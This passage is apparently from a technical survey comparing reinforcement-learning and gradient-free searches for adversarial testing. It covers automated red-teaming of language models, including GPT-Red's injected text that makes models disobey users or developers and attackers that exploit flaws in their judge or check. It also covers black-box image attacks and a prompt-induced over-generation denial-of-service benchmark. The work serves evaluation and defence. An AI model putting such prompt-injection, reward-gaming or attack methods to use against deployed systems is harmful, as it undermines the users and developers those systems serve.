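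A policy can also satisfy a novelty term without becoming usefully more varied. When the term measured only the first word, the questioner changed that word and kept asking the same kind of question. The entropy of the first two words fell to 0.16, and the failure rate rose to 63.98%.

Asking more questions per photograph increased the number of skills from 78 with one question to 126 with two and 137 with four. Part of this increase may come from how skills were counted. A skill counted only if more than 20 questions tested it, and asking more questions makes that threshold easier to reach.

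The figures depend on another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which judged whether questions were valid and answers wrong. People agreed with it on 80% of 2,000 judgements of validity and 75% of 1,200 judgements of answers. If the judge made random mistakes at the same rate for every method, those mistakes would shrink the measured differences, so the trained questioner's true advantage would be larger than measured. But training may have led the questioner towards questions that are hard to judge, in which case its true advantage would be smaller than measured. This is less likely because the questioner trained with a different judge, but it is still possible.

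### A diversity reward that made training collapse

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted an attacker that could pursue goals it had not seen in training. They gave an eight-billion-parameter language model a goal, a specific example of it and a suggested approach, and trained it with GRPO on about 36,000 such combinations. A judge model checked each reply against a list of questions written for the goal. In the setting that worked best, the reward was −0.2 for a badly formatted attempt, 0 for a failed one and 1 for a success.

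Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the goals used in training. On new goals, where programs rather than a judge model checked the results, the rate rose from 20.87% to 29.35%. The much smaller gain on new goals suggests that much of what the attacker learned was specific to the training goals or to the judge. In earlier attempts to train on a single goal with a simple automatic check, the attacker produced less complex attacks and exploited flaws in the check more often.

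Successful attacks were slightly less varied after training, even with so many goals. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore tried adding a second reward for attacks that differed from a fixed collection written by the untrained model. In one setting, success on training goals fell a little, but both variety and success on new goals increased. In another setting, which had been the best without the second reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on training goals.

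They did not find the cause. The diversity reward may have been too large compared with the reward for success. They weighted the two equally, and their description of the collapsed run gives the reward for success as 0.2 rather than 1. A policy could then earn more by writing something unusual than by succeeding. Even with better-tuned weights, a policy that always writes the same text can still earn the full diversity reward, as long as that text is unlike the fixed collection. Comparing each attempt with the policy's own recent attempts, as Hong and colleagues do, penalizes such repetition.

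### Many targets instead of one

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language-model agent for red teaming, on a far larger scale. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for the company's recent GPT-5 models. The agent mainly searches for text that makes another model disobey its user or developer when placed in websites, files or messages. It can test drafts on that model before submitting a final attempt, and it earns a reward only for a valid success. The models it attacks train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting attacks and completing their original tasks.

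In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training the attacker without updating its opponents made this more likely, which fits Tava's result with the frozen defender. With many defenders that resisted different kinds of attack, the attacker had to look for each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against nine fixed models, then tried each successful attack on the other eight and found that the attacks did not always transfer.

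This shows that the attacker adapted to different models, but not that it found varied failures in any one of them. The report describes strong variety across attempts in the same setting, but bases this on inspection rather than measurement. An evaluator testing a single model could try something similar with several versions of the model or several system prompts. But these variants might share the same main weakness, and one attack would then still work on all of them.

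### What carries over to a search with PPO

Tava, Jain and colleagues, and Padmakumar and colleagues all used GRPO, while Hong and colleagues used PPO. In its outline of GPT-Red's training loop, OpenAI specifies reinforcement learning but doesn't name the algorithm. PPO uses a critic and GRPO doesn't, but this doesn't change the objective. The proof that maximizing reward favours a narrow policy depends only on the objective, so it applies to all of these methods.

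The search may narrow at a different speed under GRPO than under PPO, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes extra weight. One success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, while a critic that correctly predicted a 6% success rate would give it 0.94 before any rescaling. In Tava's first three runs, groups with a single success accounted for 45–66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates. That share later fell to 2–8%, but the narrowing continued, so these groups can't fully explain it.

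An evaluator who adds a novelty reward to PPO should give the critic some information about past failures, such as how often the search has already found similar ones. Otherwise the same input can earn different rewards at different times, and the critic can't predict the difference. The novelty measure should also match the kind of variety the evaluator wants. For images, pixel distance would reward irrelevant noise, so it may be more informative to compare the wrong classes predicted or the regions altered.

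In image searches, the policy often draws changes from a single bell curve, so it can't concentrate on two separate failures at once, however large the entropy bonus. It can only settle on one of them or widen until it covers both, along with the harmless inputs in between. To find both, the evaluator can use a policy with several bell curves, or run several searches from different starting points and lower the reward for failures that earlier searches found.

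## How gradient-free search works and what it shares with PPO

Like PPO, gradient-free searches learn only from the errors that queries return, but they don't train a policy network. The simplest ones keep a single altered input and replace it whenever they find a better one. Others keep a population of inputs, a normal distribution to sample from, or a statistical model of the error. One of these methods, natural evolution strategies, makes the same update as a basic policy gradient in a single-step search, so comparing it with PPO shows what PPO's extra parts add.

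### Random search

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposes SimBA, a search that takes fewer than 20 lines of code. It works through a list of perpendicular directions, each of which might change one colour value of one pixel.

1. Pick a direction at random that the search hasn't used yet.
2. Add a small step in that direction to the image and query the classifier. If the confidence in the right class falls, keep the step.
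3. Otherwise subtract the step instead, and keep that if the confidence falls. If neither helps, leave the image as it was.

Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are at right angles to each other, $T$ kept steps of size $s$ move the input an $L_2$ distance of $s\sqrt T$. The evaluator can therefore work out in advance how many steps a distortion budget allows. For example, a budget of 2 allows a hundred kept steps of size 0.2.

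The choice of directions matters a lot. Guo and colleagues also tried smooth wave patterns that cover the whole image. In their test on the ResNet-50 classifier, adding or subtracting a step lowered the confidence for 98% of the wave patterns but only 73% of the single-pixel changes. The wave patterns were faster on most images, but they failed on some where single-pixel changes eventually succeeded.

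*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a whole square of pixels at a time. With an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, each of which raises or lowers pixel values by the full $\epsilon$. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets every colour channel inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from the original, and keeps the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. Nearly every pixel is therefore at the limit from the first query, whereas the PPO search of Domico and colleagues builds up to its budget in small steps.

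The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a search of 10,000 steps, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3. An $L_2$ limit applies to the combined change across all the squares, so the search removes the change from one square to make room for change in another.

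Andriushchenko and colleagues criticize SimBA because it adds only small changes and cannot undo a poor one, since every later direction is at right angles to it. Square Attack can overwrite an earlier square. But both searches keep only improvements, so both can get stuck, as can the PPO search of Domico and colleagues.

### Genetic search and Bayesian optimization

Genetic search keeps many candidates at once, so it depends less on one starting point. *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Yu, 2021) describes the standard version for candidates written as strings of zeros and ones. The program picks two candidates as parents and swaps all their digits after a random position. If the parents are 01001 and 10100 and the swap comes after the second digit, the children are 01100 and 10001. The program then flips a few digits at random, queries the model with each child, and keeps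 the best candidates from both generations.

The digits can stand for anything the evaluator can switch on or off, such as the modifications in an Android malware test. Swapping works best when neighbouring digits are useful together, because the children can then inherit the whole group.

Bayesian optimization uses extra computing time to reduce the number of queries. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the error for any input and how uncertain that prediction is. A formula called the acquisition function combines the two numbers to choose the next query. Suppose it adds twice the uncertainty to the predicted error. An input with a predicted error of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 1.2, and one with 0.8 and 0.3 scores 1.4, so Bayesian optimization queries the second input even though its predicted error is lower. It then refits the surrogate and repeats.

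Searching with a surrogate is attractive when each query is slow or expensive, as in the network-routing tests of Alizadeh and colleagues, and a few numbers can describe the input. If the input takes many numbers to describe, the queries are too sparse for the surrogate to predict well. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Guide Exploration in Robot Policy Learning?* (2026) describes this problem for robot policies, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say that Bayesian image searches are competitive only when the query budget is low.

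### Natural evolution strategies are a policy gradient

Natural evolution strategies (NES) draw inputs from a probability distribution and shift the distribution towards the better ones. Take a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and a fixed spread $\sigma$, and write each draw as $\delta=\mu+\sigma z$, where $z$ contains independent standard normal numbers. The expected reward depends only on the mean:

$$J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[R(\mu+\sigma z)\big]$$

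The score function for the mean, $(\delta-\mu)/\sigma^2$, then equals $z/\sigma$. Multiplying it by the reward and averaging, as in the earlier derivation, gives the gradient and its estimate from $n$ queries:

$$\nabla_\mu J=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[R(\mu+\sigma z)\,z\big]\;\approx\;\frac1{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^n R(\mu+\sigma z_i)\,z_i$$

This is the NES estimator. It is also the single-step policy gradient for a policy whose only parameters are the means, because both come from differentiating the same expected reward in the same way. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) derives it for search distributions in general, without mentioning agents or episodes.

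Since clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, PPO's first gradient with this policy is

$$\frac1{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^n\hat A_i\,z_i$$

which is the NES estimate with a baseline subtracted from each reward. What the program does with the estimate can differ. Ilyas and colleagues use NES on images and keep only the sign of each component, so every pixel moves by the same amount before the program clips the result to the distortion budget. Many PPO programs use the optimizer Adam, whose very first step is also almost exactly a sign step.

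The word "natural" refers to a correction that matters once the spread can change. The plain estimate has $\sigma$ in the denominator, so steps grow as the curve narrows. Wierstra and colleagues show that the plain update can't settle on the minimum of $z^2$, because a narrow curve causes a huge overshoot that restarts the search. The natural gradient rescales the update by how much it changes the distribution. For the mean, this multiplies the step by $\sigma^2$, so steps shrink as the curve narrows. With a fixed spread, the correction changes only the step length, and the evaluator can absorb it into the learning rate.

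Ilyas and colleagues also adapted NES to services that return less information. If the service returns only its top few scores, the search starts from a photograph of the intended wrong class and gradually blends in the original image, while keeping that class among the returned results. If the service returns only labels, the search sends many slightly noisy copies of each image and uses the wrong class's average rank as a substitute score, so each score takes many queries.

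### Paired queries

Ilyas and colleagues query in pairs, at $\mu+\sigma z$ and $\mu-\sigma z$. Averaging the two terms of the estimate gives

$$\frac{R(\mu+\sigma z)\,z-R(\mu-\sigma z)\,z}{2\sigma}=\frac{R(\mu+\sigma z)-R(\mu-\sigma z)}{2\sigma}\,z$$

Adding a constant $b$ to every reward leaves the difference in the numerator unchanged, so pairing cancels any constant baseline without having to estimate it. For example, suppose the input is a single number, the reward is $5+3\delta$, the mean is 0 and the spread is 0.1. The draws $z=1$ and $z=-1$ give rewards of 5.3 and 4.7. Used separately, they give gradient estimates of 53 and −47. The paired formula gives 3, the exact gradient.

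An evaluator can use paired draws in PPO. On the first gradient step, both members of a pair have the same state and therefore the same baseline, which cancels. In a single-step search, the critic then has no effect on that step.

The drawback is that each pair explores only one direction. With 50 queries on a 3,072-number image and a linear reward, 25 pairs give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.09, while 50 separate draws with a perfect baseline give 0.13. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) measured this trade-off in large language models by replacing pairs with separate draws and using the mean reward of the other draws as the baseline. With the same number of evaluations, the squared error of the estimate fell by about half, as theory predicts, but the final results hardly changed. Of 14 comparisons, 13 were inconclusive and the other gained 0.6 percentage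 points. The paper reports much larger gains at equal running time, which came from fitting in more updates.

Pairing can also fail when the model under test samples its answers at random. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from pairing when training a model on mathematics problems. The model samples a new answer for each evaluation, and the two answers in a pair soon diverge, so their rewards share little noise that could cancel.

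### Remembering earlier queries: Bandits and CMA-ES

Basic NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step, while the 2018 Bandits attack keeps a running estimate, $v$, and improves it. At each step, the attack draws a random direction $u$ and forms two new directions by adding a small multiple of $u$ to $v$ and subtracting the same multiple from $v$. It queries the model with the image moved a little way along each one. It then shifts $v$ towards the direction that gave the larger error, in proportion to the difference in error, and moves the image along $v$.

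This relies on two assumptions, or priors. The first is that the gradient changes little between steps, so an old guess is still useful. The second is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, so $v$ needs only one value per tile and colour. For a large photograph, a 50 by 50 grid reduces the number of values in $v$ from 150,528 to 7,500. If the second assumption held exactly, this would raise the cosine of a basic NES estimate from 0.018 to 0.08, given 50 draws and a perfect baseline. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention that later evolutionary image searches use the same tiling.

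Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) adapts both the position and the shape of the bell curve it samples from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) describes its loop.

1. Draw a population from a bell curve with mean $m$, step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$.
2. Query the model with each draw and rank the results.
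3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the best draws.
4. Raise the step size if recent moves of the mean lined up, and lower it if they cancelled out.
5. Stretch the curve along directions that have worked:

$$C\leftarrow(1-a-b)\,C+a\,C_{\text{best}}+b\,C_{\text{path}}$$

$C_{\text{best}}$ comes from the best samples of the current generation, and $C_{\text{path}}$ comes from the mean's recent path. The small weights $a$ and $b$ control how quickly older information loses influence.

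A full covariance matrix lets the search follow a narrow diagonal valley, but its size grows with the square of the dimension. When searching over 48 numbers, the matrix has 1,176 separate entries. This rises to 4.7 million for 3,072 numbers and 11.3 billion for a large photograph. Wierstra and colleagues recommend the full matrix in low dimensions and only its diagonal in high dimensions.

The dimensions below are rough guides, since they depend on the query budget and on how smooth the error is.

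| Method | Feedback it needs | Inputs it suits |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA, Square Attack | Scores | Images with thousands of numbers or more |
| Genetic search | Enough to rank candidates | Lists of edits, or images divided into tiles |
| Bayesian optimization | Scores | Up to about 20 numbers, with expensive queries |
| NES | Scores, or labels with many extra queries | Any continuous input, with more queries as the dimension grows |
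| Bandits | Scores | Large images |
| CMA-ES | Enough to rank candidates | Tens to a few hundred numbers |

### Turning single-step PPO into something like CMA-ES

Viquerat and colleagues started with PPO and moved toward CMA-ES. They had been using PPO-1, a single-step version of PPO, for engineering problems, and its bell curve had the same spread in every direction. Their replacement, policy-based optimization (PBO), learns a full covariance matrix. Arbitrary correlations usually don't form a valid matrix, so the network outputs angles, and a formula from finance turns any set of angles into a valid correlation matrix. Searching over $d$ numbers requires $d(d-1)/2$ angles, or 45 when $d = 10$.

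Of PBO's three networks, the one for the mean trains only on the latest generation of draws, while those for the spreads and the correlations use the last 8 and 16 generations, because a shape takes more data to learn than a position. Viquerat and colleagues first tried to correct for the age of these draws with probability ratios, as PPO does, but the updates became unstable near the optimum. They dropped the ratios and simply shrink older rewards by a factor per generation:

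$$\eta=1-e^{-0.35d}$$

A reward from seven generations ago keeps less than 1% of its weight with two numbers and 81% with ten. PBO is no longer PPO in the strict sense because it has neither probability ratios nor clipping.

PBO was tested against PPO-1, CMA-ES and a basic evolution strategy on standard test functions with 2 to 10 inputs. Every method had the same starting point and the same number of draws per generation (6 for two inputs, 10 for ten), and results were averaged over ten runs. On a simple bowl and on the two-input Rosenbrock function, which has a narrow curved valley, PBO did about as well as CMA-ES and much better than the other two. In one run it reached the bottom of the valley within about 100 generations, or 600 evaluations. PBO converged faster than CMA-ES on the Branin function, which has two equally good minima, and made faster progress on the Rosenbrock function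 with five and ten inputs. All four methods got stuck on the Griewank function, which has many local minima.

PPO-1 and the basic evolution strategy performed almost identically on the first two functions, as expected given their shared gradient. This suggests that clipping and a policy network contributed little there. The improvement came from learning the shape of the curve.

In a second test, which was more like a real search, PBO set four numbers that control a chaotic system, using 16 draws per generation. When the reward was the time the system spent in a target region, the search converged after about 100 generations, or 1,600 evaluations. When the reward was the number of times the system switched sides, most draws received little or no reward and the search never clearly converged, although the final control roughly produced the intended behavior. None of these tests has more than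 ten inputs, so they don't show that learning correlations would help for an image with thousands.

### What PPO adds and when it is worth having

The most useful addition is a policy that depends on the input, because it can take changes that worked on similar images and propose them for a new one. In effect, it can learn the kind of prior that is written by hand in Bandits. The training queries are worthwhile only if the policy is used on many inputs and the target model tends to fail on them in similar ways. Otherwise, it is better to run a new gradient-free search for each input.

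A learned critic helps only when the expected reward varies between states, so a search on one fixed image can use paired queries or the batch mean instead. Reusing queries with PPO's clipped objective helps mainly when the policy controls few numbers. Gradient-free methods can also reuse information. CMA-ES carries its covariance matrix forward, and Wierstra and colleagues describe a version of NES that reuses old samples to save evaluations.

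Assigning credit to individual steps matters only if the search builds an input piece by piece. Random search over whole sequences of edits gets one score per sequence, while PPO can use the rewards and the critic's predictions to estimate which edits helped. This helps if the intermediate scores are informative. With a single reward at the end and a poor critic, PPO has little more information than a gradient-free search.

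### Evolution strategies for training the policy itself

An evaluator can train a reusable policy with an evolution strategy instead of PPO. The strategy adds noise to the policy network's weights, runs each altered network for whole episodes, and moves the weights towards the networks that received more reward. The search has one dimension for each weight, so for years the method seemed unworkable for large networks.

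In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained seven language models with up to eight billion parameters using an evolution strategy that needed only 30 altered copies of the model per update. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The evolution strategy beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models. The largest Qwen model solved 66.8% of the puzzles after training with the evolution strategy, compared with 55.1% after PPO and at most 54.2% after GRPO. For the largest Llama model, the figures were 61.2%, 42.8% and 51.3%. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

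On a wider range of tasks, the advantage depends on how many attempts the model gets. Ba and colleagues gave GRPO and an evolution strategy the same computation. After training on hard mathematics, GRPO raised the average first-attempt success rate from 47.7% to 52.9%, and the evolution strategy only to 49.9%. With 32 attempts per question, the evolution strategy was slightly ahead, at 78.9% to GRPO's 78.0%. On a Llama model trained on easier problems, the 32-attempt rate rose from 78.6% to 80.4% with the evolution strategy and fell to 77.0% with GRPO.

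The rate over many attempts is closer to what an evaluator wants, since one error within the query budget is enough. But the two methods generated different numbers of answers with the same amount of computation. In training, the evolution strategy used 32 noise directions per update, while GRPO used eight answers per question and also needed computation for backpropagation. If each answer were a paid query to the model under test, the evolution strategy would use about four times as many per question.

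Evolution strategies also change the weights far more than GRPO does, which could matter for a language-model policy that has to keep writing valid text. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) links these larger changes to the loss of earlier skills. Ba and colleagues measured a change about 40 times as large as GRPO's but found that performance on other tasks mostly held up. They suspect that the forgetting in the earlier paper came from overfitting to a small training set.

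*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) reports that, for long stretches of such training, all 30 altered models scored worse than the unaltered one, yet the unaltered model kept improving from update to update. This finding also applies to searches over inputs. Moving only toward the best of the 30, with the step scaled down to the size of a normal update, also worked, but more slowly than using the weighted average.

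A search can improve its mean even when almost every draw is worse than the mean. Suppose it controls 3,072 numbers, each drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward has a slope of 1 in the best direction, but it also curves downwards, so moving a distance $s$ in any direction lowers it by $0.05s^2$. A typical draw lies 5.5 from the mean, so it loses about 1.5 to the curvature and gains or loses only about 0.1 from the slope. The differences between draws still carry some information about the slope, and averaging over 30 draws gives a direction whose cosine with the best direction is about 0.09. Moving the mean 0.5 in that direction raises the reward by about 0.03 on average.

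A keep-if-better search with the same noise would reject all 30 draws and stay where it was. The example also shows that logging every query, as is usually advised, can miss an error, because the mean of a PPO or NES policy can already cause one when none of its draws do. Querying the mean as well takes one extra query per update.

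## What each method finds for the same number of queries

The same search can produce very different results in different studies. When Krone and colleagues ran Square Attack on a ResNet-18 classifier for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, it succeeded on every image and needed 147 queries on average. When Domico and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-50 for the same dataset, it succeeded on 53% of images and needed 335 queries per success. The distortion budget probably explains most of the difference, because Krone and colleagues allowed an $L_2$ distance almost six times as large. An evaluator comparing two searches therefore needs to test them under the same conditions.

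### What a fair comparison holds equal

Six conditions have to match before a difference in results can be put down to the methods:

- What the searcher can see. Scores are an advantage over labels alone, and so is a substitute model, the training log of the system under test or the internal state of a simulator.
- How far the input may change, under the same norm. A limit on every image is stricter than an average, because an average distortion of 0.30 can include many changes above 0.30.
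- How many queries a search may spend on one input before it counts as a failure.
- Which inputs the search starts from, and whether the model already gets some of them wrong.
- How much effort went into tuning each method, and on which model.
- How many queries a reusable policy used in training.

Even when all six match, the average number of queries per success can be misleading. Suppose one search succeeds on 50 easy images with 100 queries each. Another does the same and also succeeds on 25 harder images with 700 queries each. The second search is better, but its average is 300 queries, compared with 100 for the first. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids this problem.

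Zheng and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions on a large scale. They ran 29 query-based searches, 16 that use the model's scores and 13 that use only its labels, in one program and against the same models and images. Among the searches that use scores, MCG did best overall, Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate a gradient, a group that includes NES and Bandits. MCG also uses a substitute model trained for the same task. Among the label-only searches, CISA, which also uses a substitute model, came first, and RayS was the best random search.

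None of the 29 methods is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the benchmark provides a baseline for PPO but doesn't test it. An evaluator who has a model similar to the target should probably try a search that uses it before training any policy. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, these searches reached high success rates with the fewest queries and stayed ahead at every distortion budget.

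The benchmark also shows that a large perturbation budget can hide most of the differences between methods. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255, no score-based search succeeded on more than 31% of images. With a budget of 32/255, all of them reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. The choice of images matters less if the sample is large. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But results varied a great deal between single images, and some images were hard for every method, so a test on 20 images could easily favour a weaker method.

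### PPO against three other image searches

Domico and colleagues compared their trained policies with Square Attack, Bandits and HopSkipJump, which uses only labels. The test images were not used to train the policies. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average number of queries per success. The figure in brackets is the average distortion for the PPO version that is penalized for distortion. Average distortion was 0.30 for all the other searches.

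| Classifier and dataset | PPO with a limit | PPO with a penalty | Square | Bandits | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 59%, 315 | 62%, 155 (0.35) | 53%, 335 | 44%, 635 | 31%, 681 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64%, 259 | 55%, 103 (0.29) | 61%, 350 | 47%, 662 | 36%, 637 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 28%, 332 | 17%, 148 (0.12) | 31%, 344 | 8%, 516 | 13%, 904 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 45%, 285 | 53%, 249 (0.36) | 48%, 263 | 39%, 556 | 30%, 705 |
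| VGG-16, SVHN | 60%, 255 | 65%, 186 (0.42) | 48%, 273 | 46%, 537 | 38%, 639 |
| ViT-B/16, SVHN | 32%, 344 | 18%, 192 (0.18) | 29%, 262 | 14%, 589 | 12%, 923 |

The headline result comes from VGG-16 on SVHN, where the penalized version of PPO reached 65% success with 186 queries and Square, the best rival, reached 48% with 273. PPO therefore succeeded 17 percentage points more often with 31% fewer queries. But its successful searches had an average distortion of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for Square, and Domico and colleagues' own tests show that success rises steeply with the distortion budget. The version of PPO with a distortion limit of 0.30 reached 60% with 255 queries. At equal distortion, then, PPO's lead over Square falls from 17 points to 12, and it uses 18 fewer queries instead of 87 fewer.

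This is also the target on which PPO did best. With the distortion limit, PPO succeeded more often than Square on four of the six targets and less often on the other two (ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on SVHN). Averaged over all six, PPO succeeded on 48% of images with 298 queries per success, and Square succeeded on 45% with 305.

A three-point lead is small but not negligible. The held-out sets contain 5,000 and 13,016 images, so the choice of images adds an error of less than one point to each rate. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because Domico and colleagues trained three policies per target and give no spread for the held-out results. The lead could come from one unusually good run.

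PPO beat Bandits on every target and on both measures, which is evidence that a learned policy can do better than an estimated gradient with a hand-written prior. Its large lead over HopSkipJump shows little about PPO, because HopSkipJump did not use the target model's scores.

The penalized version is hard to rank. On VGG-16 and CIFAR-10 it needed 103 queries per success, compared with 350 for Square, and its average distortion was slightly lower. But if some of its successes had distortion well below 0.30, others must have exceeded 0.30, which Square was not allowed to do. A fair comparison would count only the successes within 0.30.

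### When the training queries pay for themselves

The table excludes the queries used to train the policies, which total about 2.5 million on the earlier assumption of 2,048 per update. If each success then saves 87 queries, as in the headline comparison, the evaluator needs about 28,000 successes to save as many queries as training used. At a 65% success rate, that means testing about 43,000 images, more than the 26,032 in the whole SVHN test set. At equal distortion, each success saves 18 queries, so the evaluator needs about 137,000 successes. These figures depend heavily on the assumed batch size. With 128 queries per update, the headline saving would offset the training queries after about 1,800 successes.

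This calculation is too harsh on PPO in one respect, because it ignores the queries that both searches spend on images where they fail. Let $p$ be the success rate, $q$ the average number of queries per success and $Q$ the limit at which a search gives up. The total number of queries for each error found is

$$q+Q\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose each attempt is limited to 1,000 queries. On VGG-16 and SVHN at equal distortion, PPO then needs 922 queries per error (255 on the successful attempt and 667 on failed ones), while Square needs 1,356 (273 and 1,083). PPO uses about 435 fewer queries per error, so it makes up for the queries used in training after roughly 5,700 errors. Most of the difference comes from PPO failing less often, which the average over successes doesn't include.

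Training also finds errors, because every training episode is a real search on a real image and the program can log its successes. If the gain on this target matched the VGG-16 average of 13.2 points, the untrained policy succeeded on about 46% of the SVHN training images, close to Square's 48%. An evaluator who wants to test those images anyway may lose very little by training on them. Training adds a large overhead only if the errors it finds are of no use, for example because it has to finish before the real test begins.

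Domico and colleagues also suggest training the policy on a substitute model and using it on the real one. Training then requires no queries to the real model, but a policy that works well on one model may do worse on another. They leave adapting a trained policy to a new model for future work.

### A search that learns from every past query

Krone and colleagues avoid the queries needed for training by starting a new search for every image. Their method, RIBA, has an actor and a critic like PPO, but it is based on soft actor-critic and uses its queries very differently. The table shows the success rate, then the average and median number of queries per success, under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

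| Classifier and dataset | RIBA | Square | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 107, 50 | 100%, 147, 67 | 99.8%, 233, 116 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 99.2%, 239, 66 | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 84.8%, 1,567, 1,021 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 100%, 311, 79 | 99.9%, 204, 102 | 80.4%, 1,154, 690 |

On CIFAR-10, RIBA needed 27% fewer queries than Square on average and had a higher success rate at every query limit that Krone and colleagues tried. However, they tuned RIBA on this classifier and ran the other methods at their suggested settings. The ImageNet tests are fairer because nearly all of RIBA's settings carried over from CIFAR-10. In those tests, the two methods performed about equally well. Square needed fewer queries on average on both ImageNet classifiers. RIBA had the lower median on ViT-B/16, but its median on Inception-v3 was twice Square's.

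Krone and colleagues attribute the difference to the vertical stripes that Square lays over the image at the start. These stripes often fool convolutional networks such as Inception-v3 almost immediately, but they work less well on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

On the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square 2,779. These averages exclude failed searches, of which RIBA had eight in 1,000 images and Square had four. If the hardest 5% means 50 successful searches for each method, counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries raises the averages to about 3,160 for RIBA and 3,310 for Square, and RIBA's advantage shrinks from 710 queries to about 150.

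Krone and colleagues also tested RIBA on a classifier trained to resist adversarial inputs. RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images and took 1,117 queries on average. PGD, a standard search that uses the model's gradients, also succeeded on 18. With so few images, the true success rates could differ by several percentage points, but RIBA doesn't seem to have lost much by searching without gradients.

### Why reusing old queries suits small budgets

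RIBA's critic predicts the reward for any proposed change to the image. After each query, the program adds the change and its reward to a store of past results, updates the critic 40 times on samples from the store, and then updates the policy 120 times. The policy updates use the critic instead of the model under test. Since the critic is a small network on the evaluator's computer, the program can differentiate it and move the policy towards changes with high predicted rewards. A search that ends after 107 queries has made more than 12,000 policy updates.

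PPO can't reuse old queries as freely as RIBA can. It has to weight each old draw by a probability ratio, and these ratios soon become useless when the policy controls thousands of numbers. RIBA doesn't need the ratios because, in a single-step search on one image, a given change always gets the same reward, whichever policy proposed it. A result from the first query is therefore still valid training data for the critic after the hundredth. This assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The critic must also predict rewards accurately for untested changes, which it may not do when they are far from the stored results.

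With a budget of 100 queries and batches of 50, a PPO search can update its policy from only two batches, and it discards the first before using the second. RIBA learns from all 100 queries together. Discarding earlier batches is less of a disadvantage for PPO when it can make enough queries to collect a large new batch for each update.

Changing RIBA's settings affected its results by more than its lead over Square. Krone and colleagues varied one setting at a time on 200 images, with three seeds each.

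| Change to RIBA | Average queries |
|---|---|
| None | 107 |
| No logarithm in the reward | 579 |
| Usual entropy target for 3,072 numbers | 306 |
| 20 policy updates per query instead of 120 | 120 |
| 20 random changes at the start instead of 5 | 115 |

The logarithm has such a large effect because classifiers are often extremely confident. Suppose a change lowers the confidence in the right class from 0.9999 to 0.999 and one wrong class gets all the rest. The margin rises by only 0.002 without logarithms (from −0.9998 to −0.998), but by 2.3 with them (from −9.2 to −6.9). The critic can learn much more easily from the logarithmic margin. An evaluator who gets poor results from a PPO search should check the scale of the reward before giving up on the algorithm, since this choice changed the number of queries by a factor of five.

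RIBA can also send several changes at once. On average, it needed 24 batches of 8 or 13 batches of 64, compared with 107 single queries. The total number of queries rises to about 190 with batches of 8 and 830 with batches of 64, so batching saves time but costs more if the service charges per query.

### A benchmark with unequal search spaces

One comparison on language models seems to favour PPO strongly. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how far inputs can push a model's answers past their normal length. Their score is the length of the answer divided by the model's context window, the amount of text it can nominally handle. On Phi-3, inputs from a PPO policy averaged 2.70 and those from an evolutionary search averaged 1.39. The PPO result is more impressive because the policy had trained on LLaMA-2, while the evolutionary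 search ran directly on Phi-3.

But the evolutionary search could use inputs of only three to seven tokens, while the policy could add as many as 64. A control on LLaMA-2 shows how much this difference in length may matter.

| Source of the input, LLaMA-2 | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added text | 0.36 |
| Random short inputs | 0.42 |
| Evolutionary search, 3 to 7 tokens | 0.47 |
| Untrained policy, up to 64 tokens | 0.91 |
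| PPO policy, up to 64 tokens | 2.04 |

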